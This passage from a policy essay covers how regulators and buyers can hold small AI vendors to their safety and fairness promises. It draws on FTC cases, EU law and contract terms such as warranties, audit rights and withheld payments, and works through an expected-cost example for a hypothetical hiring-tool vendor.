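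### Air AI's $18 million judgment

Air AI sold small businesses business coaching and "conversational AI" that was supposed to replace their customer service staff. Some customers also paid up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the software. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) accused the company of taking roughly $19 million through false claims about what buyers would earn. It also alleged that the software was glitchy and that Air AI rarely honoured its refund guarantees. The case involved no safety or fairness pledge, but it is relevant here because of what happened when the FTC tried to collect.

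In March 2026 Air AI and its owners agreed to a judgment of $18 million. The FTC suspended most of it because they could not pay, and required $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total. If the FTC shares that sum among customers in proportion to their losses, someone who lost $30,000 will get back about $80.

The FTC also accused FBA Machine, which sold online shops supposedly run by AI, of defrauding customers of more than $15 million. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the $15.7 million judgment, like the one against Air AI, was partly suspended because the defendants could not pay it.

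The FTC may have an even weaker claim to money from a vendor that breaks a safety pledge. A first violation of Section 5 alone usually carries no fine, although companies sometimes agree to pay in a settlement. Air AI was also accused of breaking two rules, on telemarketing and on selling business opportunities, which gave the FTC a firmer basis for demanding money, but a hiring-tool vendor that skips its promised bias tests may not have broken either rule.

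### Why larger penalties do not deter a company without assets

Air AI's owners could pay very little of the $18 million. Since S counts only what a vendor can pay, better detection deters such a company more than a larger penalty does. Suppose a vendor with $40,000 in the bank can save $30,000 by skipping its bias tests, and has a 20% chance of getting caught and facing a $2 million penalty. Its expected loss is $8,000, which is 20% of the $40,000 it can pay, so it skips the tests. Leaving aside any customers it might lose, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 75% before skipping them became a losing choice.

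An owner can also keep a company poor by taking the profits out as they arrive. The FTC alleged that Air AI and five related companies moved more than $23 million between their bank accounts, and that all six gave the same address, apparently a co-working space. The FTC treated the six as a single enterprise, with each liable for the others' actions. Tracing money in this way would be expensive for a school or clinic bringing its own claim.

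### What a company without money can still lose

A ban hurts a vendor even if there is no money to collect. Air AI's owners may no longer sell business opportunities, which were a large part of their trade. They may still sell AI software if they describe it truthfully, and Workado may still sell detectors. An order like either of these would not keep a careless vendor of school or hiring software out of its market.

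Personal liability makes a ban harder to avoid. The owners of a limited company can normally close it without having to pay its debts, but the FTC can also sue the people who directed or took part in the deception. It named all three of Air AI's owners as defendants, so the restrictions will still apply to them at their next company. Workado was the only respondent in its case, so the order binds the company and its successors but probably not a founder who starts an unconnected company.

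Reporting duties make it harder to hide a later breach. Air AI and its owners must keep business records and file sworn reports for 20 years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026). The $18 million stays suspended only if they told the truth about their finances, so anyone who hid assets risks owing far more than $50,000. Workado must tell the FTC within 14 days if it files for bankruptcy or dissolves. These duties help mainly with repeat offenders, because they begin only after the FTC has brought a case.

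All of this adds an amount to S in the inequality that does not depend on the company's bank balance. A founder who hopes to spend a career selling to hospitals has much more to lose from a public order that names them than one who plans to move on to something else. Buyers can make such orders count for more by searching the FTC's website for the founders' names as well as the company's.

Most vendors will never face such a case. The FTC's case against Air AI was only its third over exaggerated AI claims in the first seven months of the current administration, according to Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case*.

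### Cases about safety, fairness and privacy

A few cases have involved claims closer to a trust and safety pledge. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of advertising it as free of racial and gender bias without evidence to support the claim. IntelliVision settled, and the order requires it to have reliable testing before it makes similar claims. Acme's hypothetical promise of "bias-free screening" could draw the same charge.

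Three months earlier, the Texas attorney general had settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to tell hospitals more about its products' limits. In both cases the company had made a specific claim that an investigator could compare with its test results.

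A large media company and two other firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold an "AI-powered" advertising service called Active Listening. They said it targeted ads using conversations picked up by people's phones and other devices, and that those people had consented. The FTC alleged that nobody had consented and that the service did not listen to anyone, but resold email lists bought from data brokers. DiResta reports that the media company agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. The false statement about consent was grounds for action even though the spying had never happened.

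The most direct test of a safety promise involves Snap, the large company that owns Snapchat. Utah, Texas and Arkansas have taken action against Snap for telling the public that its My AI chatbot was "safe and age-appropriate" and "designed with safety in mind". *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the states' allegation that the chatbot advised users on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. Snap might call "designed with safety in mind" puffery because the phrase is vague, but a parent choosing an app for a 13-year-old could reasonably take it to mean that someone had checked for such answers. If the states win, vendors of school chatbots will have to be more careful with such phrases.

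Private plaintiffs have a harder time. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer has to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, or under a state consumer law. Some state consumer laws do not protect organisations that buy for business use. The people harmed by a broken pledge often have an even weaker case. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool has probably never seen the vendor's website and would struggle to show that the vendor's promise misled them. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, which applies whether or not the vendor promised anything.

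### Current federal policy

Since 2025 the FTC has become less willing to act against an AI company that has not made a false claim. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC is to review past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, benefited that December. A year earlier it had accepted an order banning it from offering a service for generating customer reviews, which its users could produce without limit, as Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes.

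The FTC set the order aside because the original complaint did not allege that Rytr had itself deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would. DiResta says the agency now follows a "dual approach", restricting AI tools themselves less but still acting against false statements about them. Julia Solomon Ensor, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told CFO Dive that the Rytr decision was "not a free pass for false or deceptive claims".

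Rytr had not broken a promise, so the FTC's reversal does not change the law on pledges. But it makes pledges more important, because a vendor's own statements may now be the FTC's best grounds for acting. The FTC reversed its order within a year, however, and may change its policy again during a three-year software contract.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate answer a system can give, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes would not count as deception, and a disclaimer in the small print would not be enough to avoid it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). The proposal was open for comment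 until 31 July, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would create no new duties, because it would only explain how the FTC reads existing law.

The proposal is mainly about political bias, but it could affect fairness pledges. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the proposal criticises a Colorado law, since replaced, because companies might alter correct results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. A hiring-tool vendor that adjusts its scores so that men and women get interviews at similar rates might face the same criticism. If so, a prominent pledge could protect the vendor by telling customers what the tool was designed to do. A vendor that made the same adjustment without disclosing it would be at greater risk.

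Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, thinks the reasoning could reach much further. If customers can reasonably expect accuracy, they can also expect a vendor to keep their data reasonably secure and to use it only for the purpose they shared it for. A vendor could then be liable for breaking a promise it never wrote down. But Moriarty points out that in an earlier case the FTC refused to treat mere silence about a product's safety as deception, because almost anything could then count. Other critics want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government acting as "the arbiter of truth". A buyer shouldn't rely on unwritten promises while this is unsettled.

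### Broken pledges in European law

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive explicitly treats a company's breach of a code of conduct as misleading if the company said it was bound by the code, the commitment was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always unfair, and so is displaying a seal without permission.

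The requirement that a commitment be verifiable serves much the same purpose as the American distinction between facts and puffery, but it is in the statute, where a vendor can read it before writing its pledge. Directive 2024/825, the law that restricts green labels, goes further for environmental promises about the future. A company making one must now publish a detailed plan with measurable targets and have an independent expert regularly check its progress. No equivalent rule covers promises about fair or safe AI.

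The European rule protects consumers, which leaves a serious gap in its coverage of small AI vendors because they mostly sell to organisations. A separate directive covers misleading advertising to businesses, but it is much less detailed and leaves more to each country. American law is broader here. The FTC treated the small businesses that bought from Air AI as consumers, and its case against Illuminate relied on the company's promises to school districts.

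### Does liability teach vendors to promise less?

If a vendor can be sued for a false promise but not for silence, its lawyer may advise it to say nothing. The Rytr decision strengthens the case for that advice, and Workado could comply with its order by deleting a number from a website. Customers might then learn less about AI products, and a vendor that had kept its promise mainly because it was public might stop keeping it.

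One reply is that the lost promises were worth little. Workado's customers are better off without the 98% figure. Workado could also have lawfully made the narrower, true claim that the underlying model scored 98% on research abstracts. That would have sold fewer subscriptions to marketers, but only because they would have learned what they needed to know.

The reply is weaker if careful vendors stop making promises too, which depends partly on which vendors can pay the penalties. Suppose 60 careful and 40 careless vendors all publish the same precise fairness promise, and the law then begins to punish false ones. The table compares two ways the vendors might react.

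| Situation | Careful vendors still promising | Careless vendors still promising | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law applies | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Careless vendors fear the penalty most | 54 | 10 | 84% |
| Careful vendors fear the penalty most | 40 | 35 | 53% |

In the middle row, liability works as its supporters hope. Vendors make fewer promises, but buyers learn more from each one and can treat the lack of one as a warning. The last row could occur if careless vendors tend to be judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay damages. A careful vendor with assets could lose them over an honest mistake, while a careless vendor with no money can keep making promises at little risk. Liability would then make promises slightly less informative.

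Nobody appears to have measured which reaction is more common among small AI vendors. Bans and personal liability should push the market toward the middle row, because they affect even people who have no money to lose.

A buyer can also ask a vendor that makes no promise why it doesn't. A careful vendor should be able to describe what it tests and offer a narrower claim that it can support. If a vendor has recently deleted a promise, the buyer can ask what evidence it had for the promise while it was on its website.

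## Write the pledge into the contract: terms and a worked assessment

A buyer can write the pledge into the contract and settle in advance what the vendor loses by breaking it, without waiting for a regulator or relying on the vendor's fear of bad publicity. In the inequality, good terms raise p, the chance that a breach is discovered and proved, or S, the penalty the vendor would actually pay. Every term has a cost, which the vendor will try to recover in its price, and most terms do nothing unless the buyer uses them.

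### The pledge as a warranty

A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement about the product is true. If the statement is false, the buyer can generally claim compensation without showing that the vendor meant to mislead. Business Law Today (2024) recommends warranties on accuracy, legal compliance and ethical standards, because they give the buyer a remedy when an AI system falls short of what the vendor promised.

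Without a warranty, a promise on the vendor's website may have no legal force. Many contracts contain a clause making the written document the whole agreement, so the vendor can argue that its principles page is not part of it. The buyer should copy the promise into the contract word for word and state that it overrides the vendor's standard terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for American federal agencies, does this in its new clause on AI products. The clause has taken precedence over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements since 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

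The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) define a system's "intended purpose" partly by the vendor's promotional materials and sales statements, and require the vendor to test the system against that purpose. A vendor that advertised its tool for hiring nurses could not easily justify testing it only on software engineers.

A vendor that expects to keep a warranty risks little by giving one. But the buyer still has to notice a breach and prove it, and the vendor has to have the money to pay, so a warranty increases S but increases p only a little.

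### What AI vendors' own contracts offer

Buyers who sign a vendor's standard contract often get no such warranty. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with online software contracts in general, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor limits its own liability | 88% | 81% |
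| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor may use customers' data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or separate small vendors from large ones, and TermScout has a commercial interest in showing that contracts need checking. Even so, the gaps on warranties and legal compliance are wide enough that a buyer should check that a contract includes both terms.

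The limits on liability matter as much as the warranties. Most online software contracts cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)*. Mondaq describes similar caps in many AI contracts, along with terms that exclude indirect losses. Suppose a school pays $8,000 a year and then spends $150,000 dealing with a leak of pupils' records. Under a 12-month cap, it could recover at most $8,000, even if the vendor could afford to pay more.

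A buyer can ask for a higher cap on the losses it fears most, such as those from data leaks and discrimination claims. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover the buyer's costs when someone else sues. The indemnity needs careful wording. The European model indemnity covers infringements of intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights", and a vendor could argue that a rejected applicant's discrimination claim is none of these. A vendor with almost no assets may readily agree to a high cap because it could never pay the full amount.

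### Rights to test and to audit

To raise p, the buyer needs the right to audit the supplier. The European Commission's clauses let a public buyer do this once a calendar year and again after any substantial change to the system. The supplier must answer questions, let its staff be interviewed and open its premises. If the audit finds a fault, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer may also publish the conclusions, which could alert other customers to the fault.

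The buyer pays for the auditor and owes the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, but that fee is waived if the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations. This is a fair way to divide the cost, but a small school district has to come up with the money before it knows whether the supplier has broken any obligations.

Testing the product is often cheaper than auditing the company. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to secure the right to test AI systems regularly and suggests testing every three or six months. For independent tests, agencies must use their own data, which should resemble real cases as closely as possible and stay hidden from the vendor. The vendor has to allow enough access and time for the tests.

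GSA's clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use of the system at any time. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that a June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. But contractors did win other concessions. After more than 75 comments, GSA mostly dropped its language about "unbiased AI principles" and asked instead for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. If even the federal government has to bargain, a clinic can hardly expect a vendor to accept all its terms.

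Buyers who borrow these texts also have to fill in the blanks. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, points out that the annex for accuracy levels is empty and the one for security measures is nearly empty. The clauses also have no terms on payment or general liability. Sanchez-Graells expects buyers without technical staff to let vendors write the missing parts and so end up accepting the vendors' own rules. The first edition of the lighter version, meant for less risky systems, had no default terms on audits or corrective action. For the model clauses to have any force, the buyer of a hiring tool must therefore add a figure, such as the 80% minimum in Acme's hypothetical pledge.

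Nobody appears to have surveyed how often buyers of AI use their audit rights. Many may not, because an audit costs money and may reveal only that the buyer made a mistake, which the manager who chose the tool may prefer not to know. In Los Angeles, where Whiteley's warnings reportedly went unanswered, the superintendent had toured with AllHere's founder to promote the chatbot. Whatever the reason for that silence, a buyer can make neglect less likely by putting the audit date in the contract and assigning the audit to someone who didn't choose the tool.

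### Payment that waits for the report

A vendor may avoid an audit if the buyer forgets to use its right to one. If part of the vendor's fee depends on delivering a report, the vendor has to act first. A missing report is itself evidence of a breach, and the buyer can notice it without an inspector or a lawyer.

The report should be due before the buyer has to decide whether to renew. If a contract renews automatically on 1 January unless the buyer gives 60 days' notice, one that arrives in December is too late, so the report should be due by about 1 October.

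Withholding the $60,000 also protects the buyer if the vendor cannot pay, because the buyer already has the money. Air AI's customers had already paid, and its owners had little left for the FTC to collect.

Waiting for payment can be expensive for small companies because they need cash. If a vendor borrows $60,000 for six months at 12% a year while it waits, it pays $3,600 in interest, which it will probably add to the fee. A careful vendor also has to trust the buyer not to invent a complaint and keep the money. The two sides can reduce that risk by having a third party hold the money and release it based on a simple fact, such as whether a named auditor has delivered a report.

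The buyer should pay for a full and honest report, whatever the result, and deal with any faults under a separate term. If the vendor gets paid only when its tool passes, it has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, which is the same problem Gujarat's factory audits had. A lawyer should check the wording, because courts in some countries refuse to enforce a sum that merely punishes. Making the payment the price of the report, owed only on delivery, may avoid this.

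### Insurance

A buyer can require the vendor to carry insurance for professional errors and data leaks. This helps most when the vendor could not pay a claim itself. With $1 million of cover, a fifteen-person vendor can pay a claim that would otherwise bankrupt it.

Insurance may do less to keep the vendor honest, and could even weaken its motive. If a vendor with a $10,000 deductible faces a $1 million claim, it loses only $10,000 plus whatever the claim adds to later premiums. The insurer can restore the incentive by requiring the bias audit every year before it renews the policy. It then does checks the buyer would otherwise have to do, and it has more reason to be strict than a certifier does because it loses money when it trusts the wrong company. A pledge is therefore more useful to an insurer as a condition of cover than as grounds for a discount.

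Buyers should read the policy itself, because a certificate of insurance rarely lists all of the policy's exclusions. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which might include knowingly skipping a promised audit. *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a guide for companies that sell services, reports that some insurers are adding exclusions for AI unless the policyholder has documented how it governs the technology. Many liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is active. If the vendor closes in June and a rejected applicant sues in September, there may be no cover unless somebody paid to extend it.

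### Conditions set by the model's supplier

A vendor that rents its model must accept the supplier's terms, which usually forbid some uses. The threat of losing access could matter even to a vendor with no money, because its product would stop working without the model. But a supplier with many thousands of customers will rarely look closely at one hiring tool. It may see the text the tool sends to the model, but not what an employer does with the resulting scores. A buyer also generally cannot enforce an agreement between the vendor and its supplier.

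The buyer can bring those terms into its own contract by asking the vendor to warrant that it complies with them and to pass on any warning from the supplier within three days. It can also require the vendor's promises about data to bind every company that receives the data. GSA does this for subcontractors that handle government data, and contractors must tell the government about any material violation within 72 hours. Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia wrote in a comment on the draft, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A fifteen-person vendor can't make a technology giant sign special terms, but it can choose a supplier whose standard terms already meet the buyer's needs.

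Suppliers also replace their models, and last year's bias test may not hold for this year's version. GSA requires notice within seven days of a material change that increases bias or weakens safety. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the new model and buyer-run tests. OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors return to the old version if the new one falls below the agreed standard. A small vendor can promise this only while its supplier keeps the old version running, so the buyer should ask how long that will be.

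### What became of AllHere's promises

AllHere's contract with Los Angeles had some good terms. According to the copy EdSurge obtained, all data from the project was to "remain the exclusive property" of the district, and AllHere had to delete a pupil's information when the district asked. LAist reported that, after the company furloughed its staff, a district spokesperson said its security terms also forbade storing pupils' data outside the United States without permission. If Whiteley is right about the servers abroad, that last term did little to protect the data.

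The payment terms protected the district better than the data terms. The $6 million was to be spread over five years, so the district had paid only about half when AllHere collapsed, and it kept the rest. Keierleber (2024), in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*, described the bankruptcy hearing that September. AllHere had listed the unpaid $2.88 million among its assets, but Toby Jackson, its former chief technology officer, admitted that it could not collect the money because it had not "held up our part of the bargain".

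Recovering the other half would have been much harder. AllHere had $18,000 in savings, about one cent for each dollar it owed. Its only listed physical asset was the founder's work laptop, valued at $500, and the company did not have the password. A warranty with no liability cap would have added almost nothing to what the district could recover.

Promises about data are harder to keep when a company closes. Legal ownership of the records continues, but somebody with the right passwords has to find them, return them and delete the copies, and AllHere had let most of its people go. Records can also be sold. When the education company ConnectEDU went bankrupt in 2014, it held 20 million student records, and millions of them were sold (Molnar, 2014, *Millions of Student Records Sold in Bankruptcy Case*).

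The European Commission's clauses let the buyer demand its data in a common file format, and then demand destruction with evidence. Those are sensible terms for a vendor that still has staff. For one that might not, the buyer needs arrangements that work without the vendor's help:

- The buyer keeps the records in its own cloud account and gives the vendor a key that the buyer can cancel.
- The vendor's software receives ID numbers, and the list matching them to names stays with the buyer.
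- The software deletes conversations automatically after a fixed period, such as 30 days.
- The buyer receives a full export every month, so that it never has to ask a failing company for one.

These take time to set up, and some products can't work this way. If a vendor refuses all of them, the buyer has to trust that the vendor will stay in business long enough to keep its pledge.

The indictment of AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, concerns investors and does not address pupils' privacy, as EdWeek Market Brief (2024) noted. She has pleaded not guilty to securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, Education Week (2026) reported. In February 2026 the FBI also searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, in connection with the AllHere contract. Carvalho denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned that June,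 according to Peetz Stephens and colleagues.

### A worked case: Acme's bias audit

The figures in this case are illustrative. Acme, the imaginary hiring-tool vendor, has 15 staff and promises on its website to commission an independent bias audit every year. The audit costs $40,000. If customers learned that Acme had skipped it, Acme would lose $200,000 of future profit and pay a penalty of $50,000, which is all it could afford. Outsiders have no easy way to check, so the chance of discovery is 5%. The expected cost of breaking the promise is

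0.05 × ($200,000 + $50,000) = $12,500

Acme saves $40,000 by skipping the audit, so it will skip it if it cares only about money. The chance of discovery would have to reach 16% ($40,000 divided by $250,000) before the audit became cheaper. An employer reading the website should therefore give the promise very little weight, unless it has other evidence about the people who run Acme.

Now suppose that the employer is negotiating a contract worth $120,000 a year, renewing each January, and gets Acme to accept this term:

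> Each year an auditor approved by the customer will test the version of the tool the customer uses, and compare its recommendations by sex, race and age. Acme will deliver the auditor's full report by 1 October. The customer must pay $60,000 of the annual fee within 30 days after the report arrives, whatever the results. If no report arrives by 1 November, the customer does not owe that sum and may end the contract without charge. If the report shows a difference above the agreed limit, Acme will correct it within 60 days or refund the fee for the remaining months.

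The employer will almost certainly notice a missing report. Allowing for a distracted finance department, put the chance of discovery at 90%. The employer keeps the $60,000 instead of suing for the $50,000 penalty, so the expected cost of a breach becomes

0.9 × ($200,000 + $60,000) = $234,000

That is almost six times the price of the audit. The next table uses different assumptions, including one that Acme expects to close soon and so has no future profit to lose.

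| Situation | Chance of discovery | Future profit at stake | Penalty or withheld sum | Expected cost of skipping | Cheaper for Acme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website promise only | 5% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $12,500 | Skip |
| Website promise, Acme closing soon | 5% | $0 | $50,000 | $2,500 | Skip |
| Report due, nothing withheld | 90% | $200,000 | $0 | $180,000 | Audit |
| Report due, nothing withheld, Acme closing soon | 90% | $0 | $0 | $0 | Skip |
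| Report due, $60,000 withheld | 90% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $234,000 | Audit |
| Report due, $60,000 withheld, Acme closing soon | 90% | $0 | $60,000 | $54,000 | Audit |
| Report due, $60,000 withheld, employer enforces one year in ten | 9% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $23,400 | Skip |

For a vendor that expects to stay in business, the deadline provides most of the incentive to complete the audit, and the withheld money adds to it. For a vendor with no future to protect, the money is the only incentive. The employer would have to withhold at least $44,444 ($40,000 divided by 0.9) to make the audit worthwhile for such a vendor. Even then, a vendor that has run out of cash may be unable to pay an auditor. The employer would keep its $60,000, but the job applicants would still have no audit.

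The $200,000 may be too high, because it assumes that Acme's other customers find out. If only this employer leaves, and Acme loses $30,000 of future profit, the expected cost of skipping the audit is 90% of $90,000, or $81,000, which is still more than the audit costs.

The last row of the table is more worrying. An employer that negotiates a strong term but pays the whole fee every year without checking for the report leaves Acme with nearly the same incentive as before.

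Acme could also buy a sham audit. Suppose a lenient firm will sign a favourable report for $5,000, which saves Acme $35,000, and the chance of exposure is 10%. Exposure would cost Acme $260,000, so the expected cost is $26,000, which is less than the saving. If the employer repeats some of the tests and raises the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected cost rises to $78,000 and exceeds the saving. The term therefore lets the customer approve the auditor, and the employer should also insist on a right to repeat the tests.

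The protection is fairly cheap. If Acme spreads the $40,000 over 20 customers and passes on $3,600 of interest to this employer, the employer's price rises by $5,600, or just under 5%. An employer that has to defend its hiring decisions in court might well consider that a good price for the protection.

### Buyers who cannot negotiate

A shop that pays Acme only $3,000 a year might withhold $1,500 and threaten to take away $5,000 of future profit. The expected cost of a breach would then be 90% of $6,500, or $5,850. A vendor motivated by money would not commission a $40,000 audit to avoid that cost.

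The shop could ask Acme for a smaller promise, such as running 200 invented applications through the tool and sending the results. That might cost Acme $2,000, and $5,850 is enough to make it worthwhile. The test would be less thorough than an audit, but the shop would actually get it. The shop can also ask for a copy of any report that a larger customer already requires, which costs Acme almost nothing to send.

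Small buyers have more power together. If 30 of them each withhold $1,500 until the same report arrives, Acme has $45,000 in withheld payments and another $150,000 in future profit at stake. The National Data Privacy Agreement, a standard contract between American school districts and vendors, includes an optional offer that lets other districts accept the same privacy terms by signing a form. A group of clinics or a local chamber of commerce could do something similar with a promise about bias testing.

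Published clauses save some legal fees. The law firm Cooley notes that private organisations can use the European clauses too. However, the Oregon State Bar warns that even the light version may be excessive for a low-risk job, such as drafting marketing text that a person will review. Sanchez-Graells's *More model contractual AI clauses* describes another set, the SCL AI clauses, which has one version that favours the supplier and one that favours the customer. A small buyer can compare the customer's version with the vendor's contract to see what is missing, then ask for the two or three terms that matter most to it.

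If the vendor won't change the contract, the buyer can still choose how to pay and which tasks to give the tool. Paying monthly costs more than paying for a year in advance, but the buyer holds on to most of the money and can leave easily. The shop can also keep the tool away from decisions that could hurt people, for example by using it to schedule interviews while a manager chooses whom to interview.
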